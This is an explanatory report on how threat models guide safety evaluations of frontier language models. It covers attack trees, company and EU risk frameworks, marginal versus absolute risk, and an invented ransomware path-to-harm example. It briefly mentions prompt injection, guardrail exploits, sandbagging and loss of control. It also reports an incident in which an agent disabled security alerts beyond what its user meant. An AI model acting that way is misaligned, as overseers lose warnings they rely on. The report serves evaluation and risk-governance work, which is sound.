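# Threat modelling as the starting point for safety evaluations of language models

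## Threat models and why safety evaluations start from them

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, write code and operate other software. A safety evaluation is a test run to learn about the harm such a model could cause. Nobody can test everything a model might do, so the test's designers must first decide which harm concerns them. A *threat model* describes who or what could cause that harm, by which steps, and what the language model would contribute.

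Most of the concern is about the most capable models, known as frontier models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term loosely for models that come close to or exceed the average capability of the strongest existing ones, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or behaviour. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the frontier by capability rather than by a fixed size or amount of training computation, and adds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions a model receives. A model with a login to a company's network can do more damage than the same model in a chat window, so an evaluator has to specify the set-up as well as the model.

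Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes evaluation in *A Starter Guide For Evals* as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". In safety work, the property measured is usually a capability or a propensity. A *capability* is what a model can do when evaluators try hard to make it succeed. *Elicitation* is the effort they put into getting its best performance, through prompts, tools or further training. A *propensity* is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions. Apollo Research gives the example of a very powerful model that could create new pandemic viruses but, because of its training, has no tendency to do so.

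An evaluator can learn little about a model's capability from a refusal, because the model may well have the skill but be restrained by a *safeguard*, a measure that stops or limits harmful use of a capability. Safeguards can fail. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose participants found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in use. Many tests nonetheless count refusals. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, the AI developer Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations, where a user can reframe a request many times over a long conversation.

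### How a safety evaluation differs from a benchmark

A general benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a common scoring rule, and people use it mainly to compare models. A safety evaluation has to support a decision about one model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That finding specifies an actor (a novice), a harm (biological weapons) and the model's contribution (meaningful help in developing them). A company could not have chosen its safeguards from a score of 80% on a biology exam, because the score specifies none of these.

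A model's biology exam score is often a good enough rough guide to how dangerous it is, but a model can score lower and still be more dangerous. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) compared a small open model with a variant that had weaker guardrails. The variant's academic benchmark scores suggested it was slightly less capable, yet its estimated potential for misuse was higher. The risk estimate depends on its own modelling assumptions, though its direction is easy to believe because academic benchmarks do not measure whether a model will refuse a dangerous request.

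Putting the word "safety" on a benchmark does not solve the problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited several benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through tools), including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of agent behaviour and labels each one safe or unsafe. The release that the audit examined has 571 records, and 52.7% of them carry the label "unsafe". R-Judge scores models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of unsafe records, π. Then

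F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 ≈ 0.69.

This program has no judgement, yet it outranks five of the 21 real models in the comparison. The model best at recognising safe records as safe, o3-mini, scored 0.702, barely above the program.

R-Judge's headline score lacks *construct validity* here, the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists what a valid capability evaluation needs: a clearly specified target, conditions for success that are both necessary and sufficient, and a stable testing environment. The target comes first, and for a safety evaluation it has to come from outside the test.

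### Attack trees and the four questions

Computer security faced the same difficulty decades earlier. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, complained that "security" means nothing until one also asks "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?" He proposed drawing a tree with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of reaching it branching out below. OR branches are alternatives. For example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the metal, or arranging a faulty installation beforehand. AND branches are steps that are all required. To overhear the combination, the thief must listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

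The analyst then attaches values to the lowest branches and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay until a bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker hires thugs to make threats instead.

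The attacker determines which branches matter. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, whereas bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. The exercise can also show that people are worrying about the wrong thing. Users of PGP, an email encryption program, debated whether to double the length of their keys, but Schneier's tree showed that an attacker would do far better to record the victim's keystrokes.

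Attack trees were one of several methods. According to Adam Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, in 1999, and Microsoft employees did much of the important work over the following decade or so. Shostack, one of those employees, later reduced the practice to four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), he explains that a team asks "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", what it is going to do about it, and whether it did a good job. He deliberately kept the wording plain so that executives and engineers could answer the same questions without first debating what counts as a threat. *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, by Shostack + Associates, defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, but notes that some security communities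 use the word for the person who acts.

Threat modelling is now routine in ordinary software projects. The UK Department for Education's *Performing threat modelling*, for instance, requires project teams to do it early in development, and to review the threat model after a security incident or whenever the threats or the system change significantly. It also calls for a check by people who did not help write the threat model.

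### Two uses of the term in AI

Companies that build products on language models use the term much as Shostack does, with the product as the thing to protect. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to begin by listing their assets, such as private data and the integrity of an agent's actions, and to map where untrusted data enters the system. The typical threat is a hijacked input, which is possible because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream. A sentence planted in a web page can therefore work as a command. Microsoft (2026) uses "prompt abuse" to mean deliberately crafted inputs that make an AI system do things it was not designed to do.

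Safety evaluations of frontier models deal mostly with a different kind of threat, one that arises from what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a person with no security training might ask a model for help breaking into a hospital's network and get it. The application has then worked as built, and the victim is a third party who may never have used it. There may also be no attacker, if a model takes a harmful action of its own during an ordinary task. By contrast, if a company's email assistant follows an instruction concealed in a message and forwards private files to a stranger, the attacker has turned the application against its owner, who can fix it.

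The two uses of "threat model" overlap at the safeguards. A crafted prompt that gets past a refusal is an attack on the application, and it can also give someone access to a dangerous capability. But the two uses address different questions, and mixing them causes confusion, so from here on this report uses "threat model" only for accounts of harm that arises from a model's own capabilities and propensities.

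### The turn to dangerous capabilities

When Shevlane and colleagues wrote in May 2023, existing evaluations measured things like gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxic language and the recitation of copyrighted text. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, proposed adding evaluations for "extreme" risks, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They asked developers to assess how capable a model is of causing such harm and how strong its propensity is to do so.

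Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape its local environment and keep copies of itself running). As a heuristic, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own aims go wrong. The 2026 Singapore Consensus still names much the same areas, but acknowledges that the science of evaluating them "is not fully mature".

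The word "sufficient" is hard to apply because a list of capabilities doesn't specify how much of each is enough, or in what combination. Shevlane and colleagues themselves pointed out that the riskiest scenarios combine several capabilities and that a human user can supply some of the missing ones. What the model has to contribute therefore depends on who is using it. *FUSE* (2026), a later framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, states that defining "dangerous capability" requires a threat model.

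*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports scores of roughly 20% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% for Claude 4.5 on Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles. Nobody can tell from these scores whether the danger has also tripled. To estimate risk, the paper first models an attack in which the attacker has no AI, then chooses a relevant benchmark for each part of the attack. It uses Cybench for parts that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, for parts that involve exploiting live systems. A tripled Cybench score could change the risk a great deal if attackers usually fail at the puzzle-like parts, but it changes little if they already manage those parts easily.

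The *baseline* is what an actor could achieve without the model, for example with a search engine. *Uplift* is how much using the model improves a person's performance over a stated baseline. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a model adds to what existing tools and knowledge already allow. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, suggests that evaluators often measure marginal risk, with web search as the baseline when the concern is dangerous information.

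The choice of baseline can determine an evaluation's result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes most companies' safety frameworks for comparing a new model with existing AI models rather than with people who have no AI. If each release adds only a little risk to the one before, the total can grow very large without any single comparison showing a large increase. The paper also criticizes company thresholds for often failing to specify whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker. Both criticisms seem right, and a threat model is supposed to state both the baseline and the attacker's level of skill.

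*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies and research institutions have widely turned to threat models. In its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises a threat model for each category of severe harm it tracks and requires an identifiable causal pathway to that harm. These threat models get a weaker check than the Department for Education asks of its software teams, since the review found that OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group approves them and no third party validates them.

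### From a decision to a threshold

How does an evaluator get from a general worry to a particular test? Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, propose four steps to complete before designing anything:

1. Identify the decision that the results will inform.
2. Describe the relevant threat models and risk scenarios. A *risk scenario* is one concrete instance of a threat model, with the actor, target, resources and time frame filled in.
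3. Derive the critical capabilities, meaning the few that would make the most difference to the actor's ability to cause harm.
4. Set a *threshold* for each, which is the level of a property that triggers a stated decision or precaution.

The authors worked at Pattern Labs, a firm now called Irregular that builds evaluations for governments and AI organisations. An earlier Irregular post, *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, starts from the blunter question "evaluating them for what?" The paper's advice comes from practice. It offers no experiment showing that evaluations built this way work better, which the authors name as future work. The case for the method rests largely on how much the paper's running example narrows down what to evaluate.

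A decision maker, such as a regulator, is considering whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The worry is that it could enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water supply. As stated, this worry is far too broad to test because it covers every such developer, every kind of infrastructure and every method of attack, with no limit of time or place.

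The first thing to establish is whether the results alone will decide if the system is released, or whether experts will weigh them. Gekker and colleagues assume that experts will analyse the results, so the evaluation can return detailed findings and need not produce an automatic verdict. They also assume that the decision maker cares only about the coming year and its own jurisdiction. These assumptions already remove a good deal of work. Evaluators don't have to write a scenario about a nuclear plant if the jurisdiction has none, or guess what attackers or defenders will be using five years from now.

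The next step is to define the actor. "Software developers" could mean anyone who can program, or only those who know the infrastructure from within. In the example, it means insiders who work as developers for the infrastructure's operators, in any sector. A risk scenario could then be that a developer at a water company, with ordinary staff access and almost no budget, decides within the year to use a commercial AI model to damage the company's systems.

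Specifying the actor does the most to shorten the list of capabilities. The developer can already program and has basic knowledge of the infrastructure, so both drop off the list. Researching the target from outside also drops off, because it might be central for a foreign attacker but is of little use to someone who works there. The developer lacks skill in carrying out a cyberattack, and the example focuses on one part of that skill, the ability to spread from one computer on the internal network to more important ones while still being able to run harmful code.

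A *path to harm* is an ordered set of steps that must all succeed for the harm to occur, as in Schneier's AND node. Its *bottleneck* is the step at which most attempts fail today. For illustration, if a path has three steps with success chances of 90%, 90% and 5%, each given that the earlier steps have worked, the whole path succeeds about 4% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05). A model that makes the first step certain raises this to 4.5%, while a model that raises the last step to 50% brings it to about 40%. Besides bottlenecks, Gekker and colleagues would count as critical the most challenging parts of the work and anything that lets an attacker operate at a much larger scale.

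An evaluation for this narrow scenario would leave out a model's skill at researching targets from outside. Even if the result were reassuring, the decision maker would learn nothing about attackers who are not employees. Gekker and colleagues accept that listing every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend starting with the main ones and refining them while building the evaluations.

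The last step is to set the threshold. Harmful code that basic security products would catch before it did any damage is probably no threat to a monitored network, so the threshold should concern code that standard products would miss. In the example, the threshold is a system that generates code which spreads through the network and causes damage 10% of the time. Based on the first step, the test should use security products that meet the certification required of critical infrastructure in that jurisdiction and that operators have in place now or will deploy next year.

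The 10% figure is less well justified. Gekker and colleagues want a threshold to be convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat model and easy for experts to agree on, but they do not derive this figure from any estimate of harm. A fuller threat model would also have to specify how many attempts the insider gets. If the first failure exposes him, his chance of success is 10%. If failed attempts go unnoticed and attempts are independent, his chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

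Evaluators will not measure this on a working water supply, so they need a *proxy task*, a safe, measurable task that stands in for the harmful act, such as an attack on a closed practice network behind the same security products. Proxy tasks have their own faults, for instance when the solution is already in the model's training data. Evaluators also need a *decision rule*, fixed before testing, for which results count as crossing a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and the system succeeds in 8 of 100 runs. The observed rate is below the threshold, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 4% to 15%. One expert could call the system safe to deploy and another could conclude that it crosses the threshold. Gekker and colleagues would much rather have experts argue about this while the evaluation is still being designed.

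## Choosing the decision to inform and the harms to cover

In Gekker and colleagues' example, the decision maker only had to decide whether to allow a system's deployment. A developer has to decide whether to continue training a model, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it to the public. A regulator may then have to decide whether to step in. Each decision exposes the model to different people and gives it different access, so evidence that settles one decision may be nearly useless for another.

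### What each decision needs

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and describes different protections for each. During research, OpenAI relies on containment, running the model in a sandbox, an environment cut off from other systems. OpenAI will also keep its frontier training environments off the live internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post.

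At this stage the public cannot misuse the model, so testing how well it refuses strangers' requests has little bearing on whether to continue training. Evaluators need to know whether the model is developing harmful tendencies and whether the sandbox would contain it. Training itself provides some of the evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes counting signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next and using the counts to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI first wanted smaller runs to provide more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*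 (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind.

Internal deployment removes much of the containment. Employees can give the model access to the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, so the model's propensities matter more. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent thought this included monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A capability test would have missed the problem because disabling an alert takes little skill. Researchers also often work with versions that lack the public model's guardrails, and a malicious insider could use one to mount a cyberattack, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out. An evaluation for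 internal use should therefore consider an attacker with better access than any customer.

Public release brings many more users, and the developer knows little about most of them. Evaluators then have to test what a determined stranger could get from the model and whether the safeguards would stop him. The threat model also depends on the terms of access. On 5 November 2026, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI had released a model built to find and exploit security flaws, but only to a small group of vetted customers. A test result that would rule out general release may be compatible with a restricted one, because restricting access largely removes the anonymous criminal from the threat model, though not a dishonest employee at one of the customers.

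A regulator has to judge many companies' models, usually without seeing inside the companies, so it needs evidence that outsiders can check and that means the same thing across developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes that emerging legislation increasingly treats companies' own safety frameworks as a way to hold them accountable. The choice of harms in those frameworks therefore has some public importance, because a regulator who relies on them will learn little about a harm that the company left out.

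### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI explains how it chooses harms in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A capability becomes a "tracked category", which the company measures for every deployment the framework covers, if the risk it creates passes five tests:

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
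3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that type of actor, using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of this baseline.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

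The wording comes from version 2, dated April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a revision was under way. On 1 September, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version in *Path to Astra*, which announced the company's first model to reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity.

Three categories meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Nuclear and radiological capabilities do not meet them because, OpenAI says, building a working nuclear weapon takes classified expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI lists them as a "research category" instead, along with four others such as sandbagging,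 where a model performs differently in tests than in real use. It promises to develop threat models and better measurements for these categories, and may track them later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. Measurability is the most questionable of the five requirements, because a harm can fail it just because nobody has built a good test yet, however dangerous the harm is. The research categories partly address this objection, provided that OpenAI does the research and moves a category up when the tests improve.

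### The EU's procedure

The European Union has a longer starting list. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. A company that signs it identifies risks as follows:

1. It compiles a list of risks that could stem from the model. As ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains, the list draws on broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.
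2. It analyses the nature of each risk, such as how fast the harm would spread and whether anyone could reverse it, and the features of the model that give rise to it.
3. It decides on this basis which of the risks are systemic.
4. It adds four risks that the chapter specifies in advance: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; and harmful manipulation.
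5. It writes risk scenarios for every systemic risk it has identified.

ALLAI notes that companies are expected to go through this process for each major decision, such as releasing a new model or starting a large training run. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once a developer has identified the risks, it estimates how likely and how severe each one is, judges whether the risk is acceptable, and if not, adds safeguards and repeats the process.

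OpenAI includes a harm in its tracked categories only if it passes all of the company's own tests. Under the EU's procedure, a company cannot drop any of the four specified risks, however hard they are to measure. The company must then make these risks concrete by writing risk scenarios. "Harmful manipulation", for example, is too vague to test. A suitable scenario might be that a political group with a modest budget uses the model to write personalised false messages to voters in one country during the month before an election. With this scenario, evaluators know whose beliefs to study, what kind of message to produce and what the group could have done by hand.

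### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

The evaluator also has to decide which kind of risk to report. *Absolute risk* is the total risk of a harm once the model is available, including what attackers could have done without it. *Marginal risk* is the part the model adds. *Residual risk* is what remains after safeguards, and an evaluator can report it in either absolute or marginal terms.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack. Without AI, 20 would succeed. With the models already on the market, 50 succeed, and with a new model 55 would. If the developer's rule is to release any model that adds fewer than ten successful attacks, its decision depends on the baseline. The developer would release the new model if it compared it with existing models, because it adds five successful attacks, but would hold it back if the baseline were a world without AI, because it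 then adds 35.

Now suppose that the rule limits absolute risk to 40 successful attacks a year. The new model fails again, but so would a model that added no successful attacks, because there are already 50 a year before any release. Conversely, for a rarer attack, a model that raises the number of successes from 5 to 25 a year meets the absolute limit of 40 but exceeds the marginal limit of ten.

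The argument for using marginal risk is that it describes what the decision will change. Withholding the model would prevent five attacks rather than 55, and would also prevent whatever good the model would have done. A capability test alone cannot provide this comparison because, as CSET points out, showing that a model can provide certain information does not show how easily people could find it elsewhere.

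The argument for using absolute risk is that victims suffer the whole harm, not just one company's share of it. The industry is also partly responsible for the baseline, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warned that small additions accumulate. If the baseline is 50 attacks and ten developers in turn each add five, the total rises to 100.

The same problem arises with safeguards. Suppose the new model's safeguards turn away 800 of the 1,000 attackers, who go back to the existing models. The 200 who remain succeed 5.5% of the time and the other 800 succeed 5% of the time, which makes 11 + 40 = 51 successful attacks. The residual risk is therefore 51 attacks if we count them all, but only one if we count those beyond the 50 that would have succeeded without the new model. If there were no other models, the 800 would succeed 2% of the time and the total would be 11 + 16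 = 27, so other companies' models account for 24 of the 51.

OpenAI uses more than one baseline. Its "net new" test always compares models with the tools of 2021, so small increases in risk from one model to the next cannot add up unnoticed. But the *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also announce the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't stop one, because a company can keep lowering its safeguards as a competitor's fall and still stay slightly ahead.

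Which risk to use depends largely on what the decision maker controls. A company deciding on one release has good reason to ask how much risk that release adds to the risk from existing models. A regulator can set rules for every company at once, so in the example it could hope to prevent up to 35 attacks. It needs that total, which it won't get from a company that reports only the five attacks its own release adds.

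Real cases seldom come with such tidy numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing marginal risk. They had in mind models that anyone can download, but the steps work for other kinds of release too. They might run as follows for the discovery of unknown flaws in widely used software, with the figures that CNA reports for GPT-6 Cyber:

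1. **Identify the threat.** A criminal group uses the model to find flaws in a browser or operating system, and breaks into computers before their owners can install a fix.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Criminals already find flaws by hand or with automated bug-hunting programs, and buy them from others.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Software makers look for flaws themselves, accept reports from outsiders and issue fixes.
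4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** OpenAI says that its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. To turn these counts into a marginal risk, one would need to know how many flaws the same researchers would have found in the same time without it.
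5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use the model too. Mozilla has begun to release fixes, and OpenAI has sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. These help only the users who install them.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The counts are OpenAI's own, and the result depends on how quickly fixes reach users and on whether criminals already knew of some of the flaws.

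In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models for cyberattacks. The evidence of marginal risk is much stronger for this model, even without a proper comparison group. Defenders had missed the flaws despite having every reason to look for them, which suggests that releasing the model to anonymous users would add substantial risk. Releasing it to vetted security researchers would add much less, and might reduce the total risk if the flaws are fixed before attackers exploit them.

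### Which harms developers cover

OpenAI now has two lists of harms. In May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet obligations under Californian law and the EU's AI Act, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its approach.

| Harm | Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own selection | Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Covered |
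| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Covered |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked | Not among the four named areas |
| Loss of control | Parts of it in research categories, such as autonomous replication | Covered |
| Manipulation | Left out | Covered |

Other developers agree on the main harms but differ on some of the rest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all covered chemical and biological weapons. Meta's February 2025 framework otherwise covered only cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic has also set thresholds for models that automate AI research. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular fields of use rather than focusing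 solely on catastrophes.

### The dispute over omitted harms

Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technologies, traces OpenAI's shifting treatment of manipulation in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published in Future of Being Human. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, had "persuasion" as one of four tracked categories, with its own scale from low to critical. The second version, in April 2025, removed it, saying it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Thirteen months later it returned as "harmful manipulation" in the document for regulators.

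Maynard sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in between. The change was that regulators now influenced the list. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select the "safety differential", and the harms that fall into it "orphan risks". From documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, he infers four filters that determine which risks remain in the companies' own frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost.

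The evidence for the first two is good, since OpenAI names both among its tests. Competitive cost is harder to establish from published documents, because a company that dropped a risk to save money would be unlikely to write that down.

In 2025, OpenAI continued to forbid the use of its products for political manipulation and to investigate influence operations. Maynard accepts that these efforts were real but objects that they were discretionary. The company published no thresholds for persuasion and committed itself to no particular response. It also did not make persuasion a research category, although it puts other risks that fail its tests in that category.

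Slow harms might also fail the test of being instantaneous or irremediable, even when they are severe. Suppose that a model's persuasive skill helps fraudsters take $3,000 from each of 100 million people over ten years. The total of $300 billion is enough to count as severe, but the losses build up gradually and governments could intervene along the way. However, OpenAI doesn't always require a direct path to harm. It tracks self-improvement because a rapid acceleration of AI research could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. One could argue for tracking large-scale manipulation on similar grounds.

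The best argument for a narrow list is that testing effort is limited. Experts in biological weapons are few, and a thorough evaluation takes a lot of their time. If a harm is reversible, a developer can watch for it after release, learn from real cases and correct the model. An engineered pandemic can't be reversed, so the developer has to learn about that risk from tests beforehand. OpenAI defends its high bar on related grounds, saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

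This is a convincing argument about where to use the most expensive tests. It is a much weaker reason to leave a harm off the list, because a reversible harm is reversed only if someone is watching for it and has the authority to act. Some diffuse harms are also hard to undo. For example, an election result usually stands even if investigators later find that a manipulation campaign influenced it.

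However, adding a harm to the list doesn't produce a good test for it. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, but Maynard notes that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory. In the meantime, a developer could cover such a harm with less effort by monitoring how people use the model and publishing in advance how many influence operations it would have to detect in a quarter before it restricted access.

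## Describing how the harm would come about

After a developer decides to cover cyberattacks, its evaluators need an account of who would attack whom, by which steps, and where the model would help, so that they know what to test.

There are too many possible attacks to describe each one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI, an organisation that builds numerical models of AI risk, sorted them by actor, target and vector (the method of attack). It favoured combinations with a history of real attacks and dropped any that were unrealistic, nearly identical to another, or unlikely to benefit from AI. This left nine scenarios, from phishing by hobbyist hackers to espionage by states.

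### The parts of a written threat model

Evaluators need more than an actor, a target and a vector to design a test. The table gives nine parts of an invented risk scenario in which criminals use a language model to carry out a ransomware attack. Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to unlock them.

| Part | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
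| Actor | A criminal group of four people |
| Motive | Ransom money |
| Skill | They can run existing hacking tools but can't write new ones |
| Resources | $20,000 and three months |
| Access to the model | A paid account on a commercial model, with its safeguards in place |
| Target | A manufacturing company with 300 employees |
| Steps | The five listed below |
| Existing defences | Standard antivirus software, backups, and security staff who work only in the daytime |
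| Baseline | What the same group could do with a search engine and the tools it can buy |

Each entry affects the test. The defences determine which security products the evaluators install on their practice network. The group's access to the model determines whether the evaluators also have to test the safeguards. The motive rules out some paths, since criminals who want a ransom gain nothing by destroying the files for good. If the threat has no human attacker, the model is the actor, and its propensities take the place of a motive.

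The steps need the most work. The numbers below, also invented, are the group's chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps have worked.

1. Find a company with an exposed weakness: 0.9
2. Break into one of its computers: 0.5
3. Take over an administrator's account, which controls the rest of the network: 0.1
4. Disable the backups: 0.6
5. Encrypt the company's files before anyone intervenes: 0.8

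The chance that the whole path succeeds is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0216, or 2.16%. A model that made the search for a company certain to succeed would raise this to only 2.4%. A model that raised the chance of taking over an administrator's account from 0.1 to 0.4 would raise it to 8.64%.

The steps most worth testing are those least likely to succeed now, because a model could increase their chance of success by the largest factor. At most, a model can make a step certain, which multiplies the chance of the whole path by one divided by the step's current probability. That factor is 10 for the administrator's account, 2 for the break-in and 1.1 for finding a company. Similarly, SaferAI saved its experts' time by not asking them about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

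### Which capabilities to test first

Irregular recommends starting with capabilities that remove a bottleneck, do the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate at a much larger scale. In the example, the bottleneck is taking over the administrator's account, where nine out of ten attempts fail.

Writing ransomware that antivirus software will miss takes more skill than anything on the list, but the group buys its ransomware ready-made, so this difficulty barely affects its chance of success. A model that could write such software would matter mostly because it would change who can attack. In one of Irregular's risk scenarios, a talented developer uses language models to write advanced ransomware quickly and sells it to several criminal groups.

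An increase in the number of attacks is easy to overlook because it need not make any single attack more likely to succeed. Suppose that 100 groups each attack ten companies a year, and about 22 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. If a model does the tedious work so that each group can attack 50 companies a year, about 108 attempts succeed. Raising the chance of taking over the account to 0.4 while keeping the original 1,000 attempts would lead to fewer successes, about 86.

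A model can also bring in new attackers. Suppose 900 groups of beginners join the original 100, also making ten attempts per group, and succeed 0.5% of the time. They add 45 successful attacks, which triples the total to about 67. But the average success rate falls from 2.16% to 0.67%, so an evaluator who tracked only that rate would think the danger was shrinking.

### When the simple calculation fails

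The calculation above is correct only if the probability for each step assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an evaluator instead uses each step's average success rate across all companies, half of which are careless and half careful. Attackers can take over an administrator's account at 20% of the careless companies and none of the careful ones, an average of 10%. They can disable the backups at 90% of the careless companies and 30% of the careful ones, an average of 60%. But attackers reach the backups only at careless companies, so the correct figure for that step is 90%. The whole path therefore succeeds 3.24% of the time, 1.5 times the rate calculated from the averages.

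*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts and finds that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which "is rarely justified". The number of pairwise relationships to check also grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten.

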